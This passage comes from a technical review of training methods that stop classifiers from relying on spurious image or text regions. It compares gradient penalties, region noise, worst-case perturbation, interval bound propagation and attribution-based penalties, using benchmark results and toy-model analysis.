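Combining noise with the gradient penalty does more than add their separate effects, because the noise changes where the penalty applies. The noise is added before the network processes the image, so on noisy batches the penalty acts on the gradient at the noisy image instead of the original one. This samples the slope a finite distance from the training images, so a network that is flat only at those images is still penalized. The experiment has no run that computes the loss on noisy images and the penalty on clean ones, so we can't tell how much this matters.

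### A benchmark with four data sets

Heo and colleagues compared more treatments on smaller problems. Besides region noise and the gradient penalty, they tested two treatments that train the network on bad cases instead of average ones. Worst-case perturbation (PGD-Ex) searches for the change to the region that most increases the loss, and interval bounds (IBP-Ex) limit the loss for every change up to a given size. Heo and colleagues also combined each of these two treatments with the gradient penalty.

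In the harder version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy takes up half the image and randomly swaps places with the digit. In the test images, it indicates a different digit, chosen at random. The plant data set contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. The background is the shortcut, and the test images have a constant background colour. The third data set contains the ISIC skin images.

The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, both as percentages averaged over three runs. For Decoy MNIST and the plants, the groups are the classes, and for the skin images they are combinations of diagnosis and patch.

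| Treatment | Decoy MNIST | plants | skin images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| region noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| worst-case perturbation | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| worst-case + penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
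| interval bounds + penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

On Decoy MNIST, noise does far worse than the penalty. This doesn't depend on one lucky setting, although the results for the penalty are erratic. In a separate test of six values of $\lambda$, average accuracy ranged from 39% to 64%, always above the 29.5% for noise. (The best of these six is below the 72.5% in the main comparison, possibly because Heo and colleagues also tuned weight decay there.)

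On the plant dataset, the gradient penalty has higher worst-group accuracy, but noise has higher average accuracy. Heo and colleagues suggest that noise works fairly well here because the background features are "spiky or unstable" and small perturbations remove them. If so, noise should work less well on a smooth, redundant decoy.

In a further test on the plants, Heo and colleagues added noise of increasing size to the backgrounds of the test images. At a variance of 1, average accuracy was 71.6% with the penalty and 59.8% without treatment. At a variance of 30, the penalty's advantage had disappeared (56.1% against 55.8%), but the network trained with both worst-case perturbation and the penalty still reached 67.5%. We would expect the penalty alone to lose its advantage if it had flattened the network only near the training backgrounds. The strongest noise looks nothing like a real photograph,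 though, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary changes of background.

The skin images give the least information about noise and the penalty. The penalty leads by 5 points in worst-group accuracy, but the standard deviations are 6.6 points for noise and 7.4 for the penalty. The worst-group measure is also ambiguous, as the separate groups show:

| Treatment | benign, no patch | malignant, no patch | mean of the two |
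| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| region noise | 62.3% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| gradient penalty | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| worst-case perturbation | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| worst-case + penalty | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The penalty makes the network better at recognizing benign lesions without a patch and worse at recognizing malignant ones. A network could produce the same pattern just by calling more lesions benign. That shift could result from ignoring the patch, since a network that uses patches treats their absence as a sign of cancer. But we can't determine from worst-group accuracy whether it did.

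Heo and colleagues tested dependence on the patch more directly by replacing it in benign images with its mean value, which made it look like skin. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for worst-case perturbation, from 98.5% to 81.6% for interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for interval bounds with the penalty. Even the combined treatment left considerable dependence on the patch. They report this test for only these three treatments, so it does not compare plain noise with the penalty.

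They also trained on a small subset of Salient ImageNet with six classes, starting from a pretrained ResNet-18. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, whereas Singla and colleagues had seen a slight rise. Adding noise outside the core then lowered accuracy by 8.9 points for the untreated network, 6.1 for the penalized one, and 0.8 for the one trained with both worst-case perturbation and the penalty. They didn't include a network trained with plain noise in this comparison either.

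### Why redundant features defeat noise

Heo and colleagues use a linear model in their Proposition 1 to explain why adding noise gives poor results on large regions. The region has $D$ features, each equal to the label $y$, and the one core feature equals $y$ plus an error of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every feature in the region.

After the noise, the network has $D+1$ independent measurements of $y$. The best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Each region feature has precision 1 and the core feature has precision $K$, so the weights are

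$$
w_{\text{region}} = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ for each feature}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{D+K}.
$$

With $K=10$ and a single region feature, the region gets 9% of the weight. With $D=100$ it gets $100/110$, or 91%, because the noise averages out across the features. (The proof leaves out the clean loss that Heo and colleagues' noise treatment also includes. Giving that loss equal weight halves the effective noise variance and raises the region's share to 95%.)

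As in the two-feature toy, a gradient penalty with $\lambda=\sigma^2$ has the same minimum as the noise. Under either treatment the region's share of the total weight is $D/(D+\lambda K)$, so the treatments differ only in how far one can raise their strength. With $D=100$ and $K=10$, reducing the region's share to 10% requires $\lambda=90$. We can set the penalty to that value directly, but the noise would need $\sigma\approx9.5$, when the features only take values like $-1$ and $+1$. Noise that keeps pixels within the range of real pixels can't come close to this strength, and noise that ignores the range trains the network on images unlike any it will be given after training.

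In the benchmark, Heo and colleagues tested a much wider range of gradient penalties than of noise. They tried values of $\lambda$ up to 1,000, but values of $\sigma$ only up to 2, which is equivalent to $\lambda=4$ in the linear model. In the example, the region would keep 71% of the weight at $\sigma=2$ but only 1% at $\lambda=1000$. A decoy that covers half of a small colour image has 1,176 input values, all of which indicate the label, so it is close to the situation in the proposition. Heo and colleagues also report that all the methods did equally well on the older Decoy MNIST, which fits this explanation because its swatches are small.

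The linear model explains only part of the result, however. It implies that raising $\lambda$ should keep reducing the network's use of the decoy, but in the separate test of six values, accuracy peaked at $\lambda=10$ and stayed near 50% from 20 to 1,000. In a network, a stronger penalty can also flatten the response to the digit, and it has no effect on a shortcut that is already flat at the training points.

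Heo and colleagues present the proposition as a weakness of all perturbation-based training in high dimensions. In their conference slides, Heo and colleagues attribute the problem to the search for the worst perturbation, which becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. That may well be true for networks, but the proposition doesn't show it, because it concerns only random noise. In a linear model the worst perturbation is easy to find. If each region feature can move by at most $\kappa$, the output changes most when every feature moves in the direction that pushes the output further from the label. The error then grows by

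$$
\kappa\sum_{d=1}^{D}|w_d| ,
$$

which depends on the total weight and not on how many features share it. A model that uses only the region has a worst-case squared error of $\kappa^2$, and one that uses only the core feature has an error of about $1/K$. With $K=10$, the core feature wins once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.32, however large $D$ is. Spreading the shortcut over many pixels protects it from independent noise and from the plain gradient penalty, but not from changes that move all the pixels together.

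### Gradient size and dependence on the decoy

To understand why the treatments work better together, Heo and colleagues measured gradients on the Decoy MNIST training images. They report the median size of the region gradient and its median ratio to the gradient on the rest of the image.

| Treatment | region gradient | ratio to core gradient | average test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 72.5% |
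| interval bounds | 6.7 | 0.05 | 68.1% |

The region gradient is about 2,900 times smaller with the penalty, but test accuracy is nearly the same. The penalized network gets more than a quarter of the test images wrong, even though gradient size alone would suggest that its dependence on the region was almost perfectly corrected.

Part of the difference comes from scale. Dividing the two columns suggests a typical core gradient of about 0.009 for the penalized network and about 130 for the one trained with interval bounds. The penalty made the network less sensitive to everything, including the digit. If the measured output is a logit, multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies every gradient by the same constant and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. In that case, the size of the region gradient doesn't show how much the network depends on the region unless we also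 know how far apart the logits of different classes are.

The ratio is more informative because such rescaling doesn't change it. By this measure, interval bounds were better at shifting the network's sensitivity towards the digit. But a low ratio isn't enough either, since that network classified only 47.6% of the worst group correctly. The ratio compares slopes per unit of distance, and replacing a decoy covers a long distance. If all 1,176 inputs change by 1, the decoy moves by about 34 units, so a small slope can still add up to a large change in the output. The slope may also change over that distance.

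Heo and colleagues conclude that the penalty suppresses the decoy but over-smooths the network, while interval bounds preserve the response to the digit but don't fully suppress the decoy. This is plausible, but the test accuracy doesn't show whether the penalized network follows the decoy when the decoy and digit disagree, or has become bad at recognizing digits. Changing only the decoy and counting how often the prediction changes would distinguish the two.

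### Penalties that suppress core features

More recent work supports the concern that a penalty can suppress useful features along with shortcuts. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied a linear model whose inputs are concepts, such as whether a bird in a photograph has wings. Experts know that some of these concepts cause the label. The remaining inputs include both unknown causes and shortcuts, which nobody can tell apart. The penalties act mainly on the weights of this mixed group.

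These penalties apply to weights rather than input gradients, but in a linear model the weights are the gradients with respect to the concepts. Hong and colleagues' L2 penalty, the sum of squared weights on the mixed group, is therefore the region gradient penalty with a mask that mistakenly covers some core features. Singla and colleagues risk a similar mistake because they treat everything outside the core mask as part of the region.

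Hong and colleagues generated data with two known causes, two unknown causes and one shortcut. When the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, all the penalties worked, because the model could get the same information from inputs with little or no penalty. When the shortcut was correlated with the unknown causes, the L2 penalty spread weight over the shortcut and the unknown causes, and the model depended more on the shortcut than before.

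This contradicts the paper's Proposition 1, which states that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut. A counterexample has one unknown cause $U$, a label equal to $U$, and a shortcut equal to $U$ plus noise. Without a penalty, the best model ignores the shortcut. With any L2 penalty, splitting the weight between two similar inputs makes the penalty smaller, so the shortcut gets some weight. The proof shows that weights shrink along certain combinations of inputs, which doesn't imply that each individual weight shrinks.

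Only one method worked throughout the synthetic tests. It penalizes each input according to its estimated causal effect. Hong and colleagues supplied the effects in these tests, setting the shortcut's to 0.001 and the others to 1, which made the penalty on the shortcut a thousand times stronger. This is much like having an accurate mask. On text data with negation words as the shortcut, stronger penalties reduced the shortcut's weights but also harmed predictions. When they penalized the first-layer weights of a small neural network instead of a linear model, the penalties failed even in the easy case. Later layers can compensate for small first-layer weights, and a penalty on the whole network's input gradient would capture this.

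*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) reports a related problem in image transformers. The method fine-tunes a network so that its relevance map, which shows the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, matches a mask of meaningful object parts. Without an extra loss keeping predictions close to the original network's, the maps closely resembled the masks but accuracy fell severely. A network can therefore satisfy a constraint on its explanations without learning to use the object well.

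Elisha and colleagues also compare their method with a gradient penalty and with data augmentation guided by explanations, using the same fine-tuning procedure and only 1,500 images. This comes close to testing both kinds of correction on modern networks. But the augmentation doesn't add noise to a region, and the test sets include sketches, artworks and unusual viewpoints, which change the object as well as the background. The paper also describes two of its baselines, GradMask and the method of Ross and colleagues, inconsistently. It presents the Ross method as a penalty on input gradients in one place and as masking gradients during backpropagation in another, and it swaps the description of GradMask in the same way.

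### Why the combinations win

Heo and colleagues' tests of different settings on Decoy MNIST provide the clearest evidence for combining treatments. Four of the settings form a simple experiment, in which a perturbation of size 0.0001 is practically none. The table gives average accuracy.

| | perturbation size 0.0001 | perturbation size 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no penalty | 16.5% | 67.6% |
| penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 59.5% | 96.9% |

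The penalty alone cuts the error rate from 83.5% to 40.5%, and worst-case perturbation alone cuts it to 32.4%. If each treatment removed the same share of errors in combination as it does alone, using both would give an error rate of about 16%. The actual rate is 3.1%, so the two treatments reinforce each other here.

They probably do so because they leave different shortcuts available. A network can satisfy the penalty by being flat at the training images and changing between them, but the perturbations explore the space between. Perturbation training may leave weak sensitivity spread over many decoy pixels, which the penalty reduces directly. The penalty might also make the loss smoother and the worst perturbation easier to find, as Qin and colleagues' experiments suggest. That can't be the whole explanation, because interval bounds don't involve that search and gained just as much from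 the penalty.

Penalties on explanations other than the plain gradient can also improve worst-case training. Heo and colleagues combined worst-case perturbation with a penalty on integrated gradients and, separately, with CDEP, the explanation penalty of Rieger and colleagues. Alone, the integrated-gradients penalty reached 26.7% accuracy and CDEP reached 14.5%, but adding them to worst-case training raised its accuracy from 67.6% to 80.5% and 84.8%, respectively. Adding a penalty on attention maps didn't improve worst-case training in a small vision transformer, where accuracy was 64.6% without the penalty and 63.1% with it.

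Outside Decoy MNIST, combining the methods helps less, and less consistently. Heo and colleagues say that the combined methods beat their components on every data set, but on the plant images worst-case perturbation did slightly better without the penalty than with it. Combining also takes more computation. Compared with ordinary training on the skin images, training took 2.3 times as long with the penalty, 4.9 times as long with worst-case perturbation and 7.0 times as long with both.

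Neither comparison isolates the effect of distance, which is the main theoretical difference between noise and the gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues let the penalty become much stronger than the noise and tuned weight decay specially for it, so the penalty's large lead on Decoy MNIST may come more from its strength than from how it works. They also did not combine the penalty with plain noise, which is the only combination Singla and colleagues tried. Neither group trained on regions with randomly replaced content, although the Decoy MNIST test images change the decoy in this way.

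A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice, once with noise and once with a gradient penalty of matching weight, starting at a small $\sigma$ where the two methods should agree. As $\sigma$ increased, any difference between the networks would come from curvature and other effects beyond the first-order link between noise and the penalty. Replacing the region in the test images would then show which network still depended on it.

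## Training methods that act beyond the training point

Worst-case perturbation and interval bounds both evaluate the network on contents of the spurious region that don't appear in the training images. Several other methods also do this, some by taking the gradient away from the training points and others by comparing outputs directly. The linear shortcut, the cubic and the clipped ramp are good test cases because all three change their output by 2 when $s$ flips, but only the linear shortcut has a nonzero gradient at the training points.

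### Gradients at noised inputs

Rifai and colleagues make the smallest change to the gradient penalty. They keep the ordinary loss on the clean input and take the penalized gradient at a noisy copy. They add noise to whole images, but a mask can confine both the noise and the gradient to a region, which gives the penalty $\lambda\lVert g(x+m\odot\varepsilon)\rVert^2$. To second order, its average over the noise is

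$$
\lambda\Big(\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\big[\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + g^{\top}\nabla(\mathrm{tr}\,H)\big]\Big).
$$

The squared Hessian appears because averaging any function over small noise adds $\sigma^2/2$ times its Laplacian, and differentiating a squared gradient twice produces squared second derivatives. A model that is flat but curved at a training point therefore no longer escapes the penalty. (Rifai and colleagues print $2\lambda\sigma^2$ as the coefficient of the squared Hessian, because they drop a factor of ½ from their own general formula.)

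Because the noise doesn't enter the label loss, the error-weighted Hessian term disappears, and so does the incentive to curve the output towards the label. The strength $\lambda$ and the distance $\sigma$ are also separate settings, which matters more than the change in the formula. With one region feature and $\lambda=\sigma^2$, the penalty on curvature $a$ is $a^2\sigma^4$ with this method and $\tfrac34a^2\sigma^4$ under plain noise, which is not a large difference. But $\lambda$ can be raised without increasing the noise.

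The table shows the average squared slope at the noised training points, which is the penalty at $\lambda=1$.

| noise in the penalty | linear shortcut | cubic shortcut | clipped ramp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma=0.1$ | 1 | 0.09 | $10^{-6}$ |
| $\sigma=0.3$ | 1 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| $\sigma=0.5$ | 1 | 2.7 | 0.63 |

At $\sigma=0.1$ and $\lambda=10$, the cubic's penalty is about 0.9, well above the loss of 0.20 for the best model that ignores the region. Plain noise of the same size added only 0.0007 to its loss. The ramp would need $\lambda\approx170{,}000$ at this noise level, and even then training would almost never draw a noisy input that lands on it. At $\sigma=0.3$, a $\lambda$ just above 1 is enough. Keeping the average squared slope small also limits the variance of the output under the noise, by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality.

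In a ReLU network with a linear output, the input gradient depends on the biases only through which units are on. Backpropagation through the penalty therefore gives every bias an update of zero at every noise draw, even though the average penalty changes when a bias moves a kink. Training can flatten the ramp where a noisy input lands on it, but the penalty never pushes the ramp's edges sideways.

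In the digit experiments of Rifai and colleagues, combining noise with the penalty gave lower test error than the penalty alone. The error fell from 1.31% to 1.19% on MNIST, from 1.65% to 1.51% on a black-and-white version of MNIST, and from 4.85% to 4.6% on USPS. These differences are small (12 images out of 10,000 on MNIST and about 5 out of 2,007 on USPS). The derivation puts noise only in the penalty, but the best network is listed in the results table only as using both noise and the penalty, so noise in the label loss may have contributed. Each noise draw takes as much computation as the ordinary gradient penalty, including the second derivatives.

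### Gradients along a path

Integrated gradients cover a whole line instead of a neighbourhood. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$
a_i = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt .
$$

Instead of the gradient at the input, training can penalize the region's attributions, which integrate the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. If the baseline differs from the input only in the region, then by completeness these attributions sum to the effect of replacing the region's content. The cubic and the ramp are still penalized when they are flat at both ends of the path, because the integral includes the rise between them.

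Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used such a penalty on a toxic-comment classifier that had learned to treat words for identity groups as signs of toxicity. They penalized the squared attribution of each identity word. Before this, the classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Afterwards, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144.

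They also ran a replacement test on template sentences that differ only in the identity word. With the penalty, a measure of how much the false-positive rate varied between identity words fell from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing every identity word with one special token brought it to 0.00. The penalty was still clearly the better correction for this task, because it raised the F1 score on ordinary comments from 0.728 to 0.752, while the special token lowered it to 0.607.

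However, attributions with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose the region has two pixels and $f = w(r_1-r_2)$. With content $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions are $w$ and $-w$. A penalty on the square of their sum is zero for any $w$. Replacing both pixels with the baseline does leave the output unchanged, but replacing only the first changes it by $w$. Squaring each attribution before adding them gives $2w^2$, which is zero only when $w = 0$. Liu and Avci represent each word by 128 numbers and add up the attributions of those numbers before squaring, so their penalty allows cancellation within a word.

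Slopes can also cancel along the path. If a model's output rises between $r'$ and $r$ and then falls back to its starting value, the attribution is zero, even though region contents partway along the path would change the prediction.

The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel receives no attribution, however much the network relies on it. If the shortcut were a black border, this penalty would be zero from the start.

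*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single baseline with the whole training set. Its method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over references $x'$ drawn from the data, so no particular pixel value automatically gets zero attribution. The attributions sum to the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output over the references.

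References are whole images, so the core features also change along the path, and the region's total attribution no longer exactly equals the effect of replacing the region. However, the penalty can work even if the mask covers only part of a spurious patch. In the earlier example of a patch with two redundant halves, changing only the masked half does not change the output, but changing both halves gives each an attribution of ½, so the penalty can act on the masked half.

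Averaging over references creates another opportunity for cancellation. If $f=s$ and the present content is 0, references at $-1$ and $+1$ contribute $+1$ and $-1$, and the expected gradient is zero. In practice, training may avoid this by accident. To save computation, Erion and colleagues draw a single reference and a single point on the path for each example at each step. If the penalty squares each sampled attribution $\hat a$, training minimizes

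$$
\mathbb{E}[\hat a^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}\,\hat a\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat a),
$$

and the variance term penalizes contributions that would otherwise cancel. For the toy shortcuts, with references at $-1$ and $+1$ equally often, the exact penalty is 1 for all three. The single-draw version is 2 for the linear shortcut, 2.4 for the cubic and 4 for the ramp, so it penalizes the steepest shortcut most. It is a squared-gradient penalty at random points between training contents, weighted by the squared distance to the reference.

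Single draws also reduce the computation the method needs. Liu and Avci's training time rose from 1 minute to 30 with 50 points on each path, and to 6 with 10 points. Erion and colleagues' method needs one additional gradient per step, and they measured nearly the same speed and memory use as for the plain gradient penalty.

Evidence is mixed on whether path penalties correct a marked region better than plain gradient penalties. Erion and colleagues mostly penalized other properties, such as differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, this more than doubled accuracy under strong noise but lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 85%, and penalizing plain gradients did not achieve the same. When they allowed a loss of only one percentage point, the gains were modest for both penalties. On the harder Decoy MNIST, where the region was marked, the integrated-gradients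 penalty of Heo and colleagues did far worse than the plain penalty. Evidently, using a path that includes the missing slopes is not enough if the penalty is hard to optimize or the baseline is poorly chosen.

Rieger and colleagues penalize the region's contribution to the final logits instead of input gradients. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), computes this contribution during the forward pass by splitting every layer's output into a part due to the region and a remainder. CDEP requires no second derivatives, but its result depends on the rule used to split the output of each type of layer. On skin images without patches, CDEP raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.87 to 0.89.

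Others have had less success with CDEP. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports 97.1% accuracy for CDEP on the original Decoy MNIST and 98.8% for the gradient penalty. On a version with pictures of clothing, CDEP reached 76.7% and the gradient penalty 89.4%. Erion and colleagues also dispute CDEP's speed advantage, which they attribute to freezing most of the network and computing features in advance. When they trained the full network on the skin images, CDEP was slower than expected gradients and used more memory.

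### Differences between outputs

A finite-difference penalty replaces the derivative with an actual change in the loss over a step of length $h$. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) first computes the loss gradient, normalizes it to a direction $d$, and then penalizes

$$
\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2 .
$$

Restricting $d$ to the region adapts this method to a mask. Once $d$ is fixed, training needs only ordinary backpropagation, which the paper found considerably more efficient for large networks than differentiating through a gradient. The method was meant to approximate the gradient penalty, but the paper points out that the approximation error also helps control how much the loss changes over a distance.

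Using the gradient to choose the direction of a step is unreliable at a flat training point, because a zero gradient gives no direction and a nearly zero one may point anywhere. When other region contents are available, one can step towards one of them instead. The next table applies this to the toy models' output, moving $s$ from one training value towards the other.

| step $h$ | linear shortcut | cubic shortcut | clipped ramp |
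| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the step $h$ is very small, the method reproduces the gradient penalty. At $h=2$, the step reaches the other content, and the penalty depends only on how much the output changes between the two endpoints, regardless of the function's shape between them.

An output-consistency loss, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(c,R)-f(c,r))^2\big]$, with $R$ drawn from a pool of replacements, acts over the full distance from $r$ to $R$. It uses no derivatives with respect to the input, so it still penalizes differences in output when $f$ has curvature, kinks or plateaus. It requires one more forward and backward pass but no label. As in the linear case, it leaves some dependence on the region at any finite $\lambda$, and it doesn't constrain the output for contents outside the pool. Comparing probabilities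 instead of logits would bring saturation back.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, apply a related idea to a network's internal features. Their masks mark the part of the image that is sufficient to determine the label, so the mask covers core features, not the region. Training alternates between two updates:

1. An ordinary step on the label loss updates the whole network.
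2. The convolutional layers process the full image and a copy in which everything outside the mask is blank. The features of the full image then pass through an extra linear layer. Only this layer is updated, to bring its output closer to the features of the blanked copy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The label and explanation updates are separate because the gradients of their losses can point in opposite directions and cancel. Blanking is a finite change, so a small input gradient at the training image isn't enough to satisfy the second update. But the convolutional layers can still encode the shortcut, and the next label update can make the extra layer pass it on again.

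Tao and Shokri trained 30 networks in each setting to tell drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones. They then removed other shapes from the test images to check whether the networks had learned the rule about heads. With 50 training images, accuracy was 77% for their method, 62% for the gradient penalty and 59% for ordinary training. With 1,000 images, it was 92%, 82% and 85%. When nine out of ten training images came from one class, their method's advantage disappeared by 1,000 images. The test probably favours their method, because both remove part of the image. The gradient penalty helped a lot on both versions of Decoy MNIST, so their conclusion that gradient penalties don't work well in practice is too general.

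### Searching for the worst content

The methods so far choose altered contents at random or from a pool. Worst-case perturbation (PGD-Ex) searches for them instead. It adds to the clean loss

$$
\alpha \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ \ell\big(f(x+m\odot\varepsilon),\,y\big),
$$

where the constraint limits the change in each region pixel to $\kappa$. At each training step, projected gradient descent approximates the maximum as follows:

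1. Start from some perturbation $\varepsilon$ within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x+m\odot\varepsilon$, and keep only its entries on the region.
3. Move each region pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip every change to the range from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$, and repeat from step 2.
5. Treat the final $\varepsilon$ as fixed and update the weights to lower the loss there.

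Heo and colleagues used seven iterations. The method needs no second derivatives, but every iteration requires another pass through the network.

Adversarial training that takes a single small step from the clean image is close to a gradient penalty. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) shows that one can interpret an input-gradient penalty as the regularization from one-step adversarial training. When the limit $\kappa$ is small, the worst change within it raises the loss by about $\kappa$ times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient in the region.

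The search can still fail in the same place as the gradient penalty. On the clipped ramp at $s=1$, the loss gradient is zero, so a search that starts there never moves. From a random start with $\kappa=1$, the search begins on the sloping part in only a quarter of cases. In the rest, it stays on the plateau and finds no error, even though the output is wrong by 1 at $s=0$, the worst content within that limit. A small nonzero gradient is less of a problem, because step 3 uses only its sign.

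Heo and colleagues saw little gain beyond seven search iterations, and on the skin images 25 iterations made worst-group accuracy unstable. They suspect the search settles on a poor local maximum, and that this is why removing the patch hurt the network trained with PGD-Ex more than the one trained with interval bounds. The 19-point difference between the two networks is only suggestive, because each had a standard deviation of about 17 points over three runs.

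### Bounding every content at once

Interval bound propagation replaces the search with a calculation that covers all region contents within the limit. IBP-Ex, Heo and colleagues' version, gives each region pixel the interval from $x_i-\kappa$ to $x_i+\kappa$ and each core pixel an interval of zero width, then carries the intervals through the network layer by layer.

A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ maps an interval with centre $\mu$ and radius $\rho$ to one with centre $W\mu+b$ and radius $|W|\rho$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit maps $[l,u]$ to $[\max(l,0),\max(u,0)]$. The method then computes the cross-entropy from the lowest possible logit of the correct class and the highest possible logits of all the others. The loss for any content within the limit is at most this value.

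Take one unit, $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(2s+c-2)$, with $c=1$, $s=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.6$, and let the output be $f=1-h$ with label 1:

- The region feature ranges over $[-0.4,\,0.8]$.
- The input to the ReLU ranges over $[-1.8,\,0.6]$. Its present value is $-0.6$, so the unit is off.
- The unit's output ranges over $[0,\,0.6]$, and $f$ over $[0.4,\,1]$.

The current output is exactly right and the region gradient is zero, so a gradient penalty does not update this unit. The interval bound gives a worst-case squared error of 0.36, whose derivatives with respect to the unit's weights and bias are nonzero, so training can move the kink outside the interval.

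The bounds become loose when units share an input, because the calculation treats their intervals as independent. At $s=1$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the two units of the clipped ramp have outputs in $[1.4,\,1.6]$ and $[0.4,\,0.6]$. Their true difference is 1 throughout this range, so the ramp is flat, but the calculated difference runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and the bounds on $f$ are 0.6 and 1.4. The calculated worst-case squared error is therefore 0.16, compared with 0.01 for the linear shortcut. The looseness is useful here, since it penalizes flatness that comes from two large weights cancelling.

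This protection depends on how the network builds the ramp. The function

$$
f(s) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(s+\tfrac12)\big)
$$

is the same ramp with one unit in each of two layers. Its interval bounds are exact at both training values, so the penalty is zero until $\kappa$ exceeds ½, and it takes $\kappa\approx0.72$ to push the worst-case loss above 0.20. A guarantee for every content within $\kappa$ says nothing about contents further away.

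In deep networks the looseness does more harm than good. When one layer of 512 ReLU units feeds another, with the usual random initial weights and half of the units on, small intervals widen about 13-fold from one layer to the next, while an actual small change keeps roughly the same size. After three layers the bound overstates the change about 2,000-fold, and training can satisfy it only by suppressing the response to nearly everything. Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers. They also start with $\kappa=0$, increase it gradually, and usually settle on the largest value at which training still converges, so the size of the network limits the range of changes the guarantee can cover.

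For small networks the method is fast. Training on the skin images took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, against 4.9 times for PGD-Ex. (Heo and colleagues claim a tenfold advantage in their text, which these figures don't support.)

### Methods and failures

The table shows whether each method penalizes a shortcut that would escape the plain gradient penalty for the reason given at the top of the column. "Slopes only" means the method penalizes slopes beyond a kink but, in a ReLU network with a linear output, doesn't push the kink itself. The path methods are assumed to square each attribution separately. CDEP is left out because its behaviour depends on the rule for splitting each layer.

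| Method | distance | curvature | kinks | saturation | isolated region contents | extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gradient at the training point | no | no | no | no | no | second derivatives |
| gradient at noised inputs | within a few $\sigma$ | yes | slopes only | if noise leaves the plateau | if noise reaches the gap | second derivatives |
| integrated gradients | up to the baseline | yes | slopes only | if the path leaves the plateau | between content and baseline | 10 to 50 gradients, with second derivatives |
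| expected gradients, single draws | up to other training images | yes | slopes only | yes | yes, if references include the other contents | one gradient, with second derivatives |
| finite difference along the gradient | up to $h$ | unless the slope is zero | within $h$ | unreliable | unreliable | one gradient and one pass |
| output consistency | up to the replacements | yes | yes | yes, on logits | yes, for contents in the pool | one pass |
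| worst-case search (PGD-Ex) | up to $\kappa$ | yes | if the search crosses them | often missed | if $\kappa$ spans the gap and the search succeeds | one pass per iteration |
| interval bounds (IBP-Ex) | up to $\kappa$ | yes | within $\kappa$ | if $\kappa$ reaches past the plateau | if $\kappa$ spans the gap | about one pass, small networks only |
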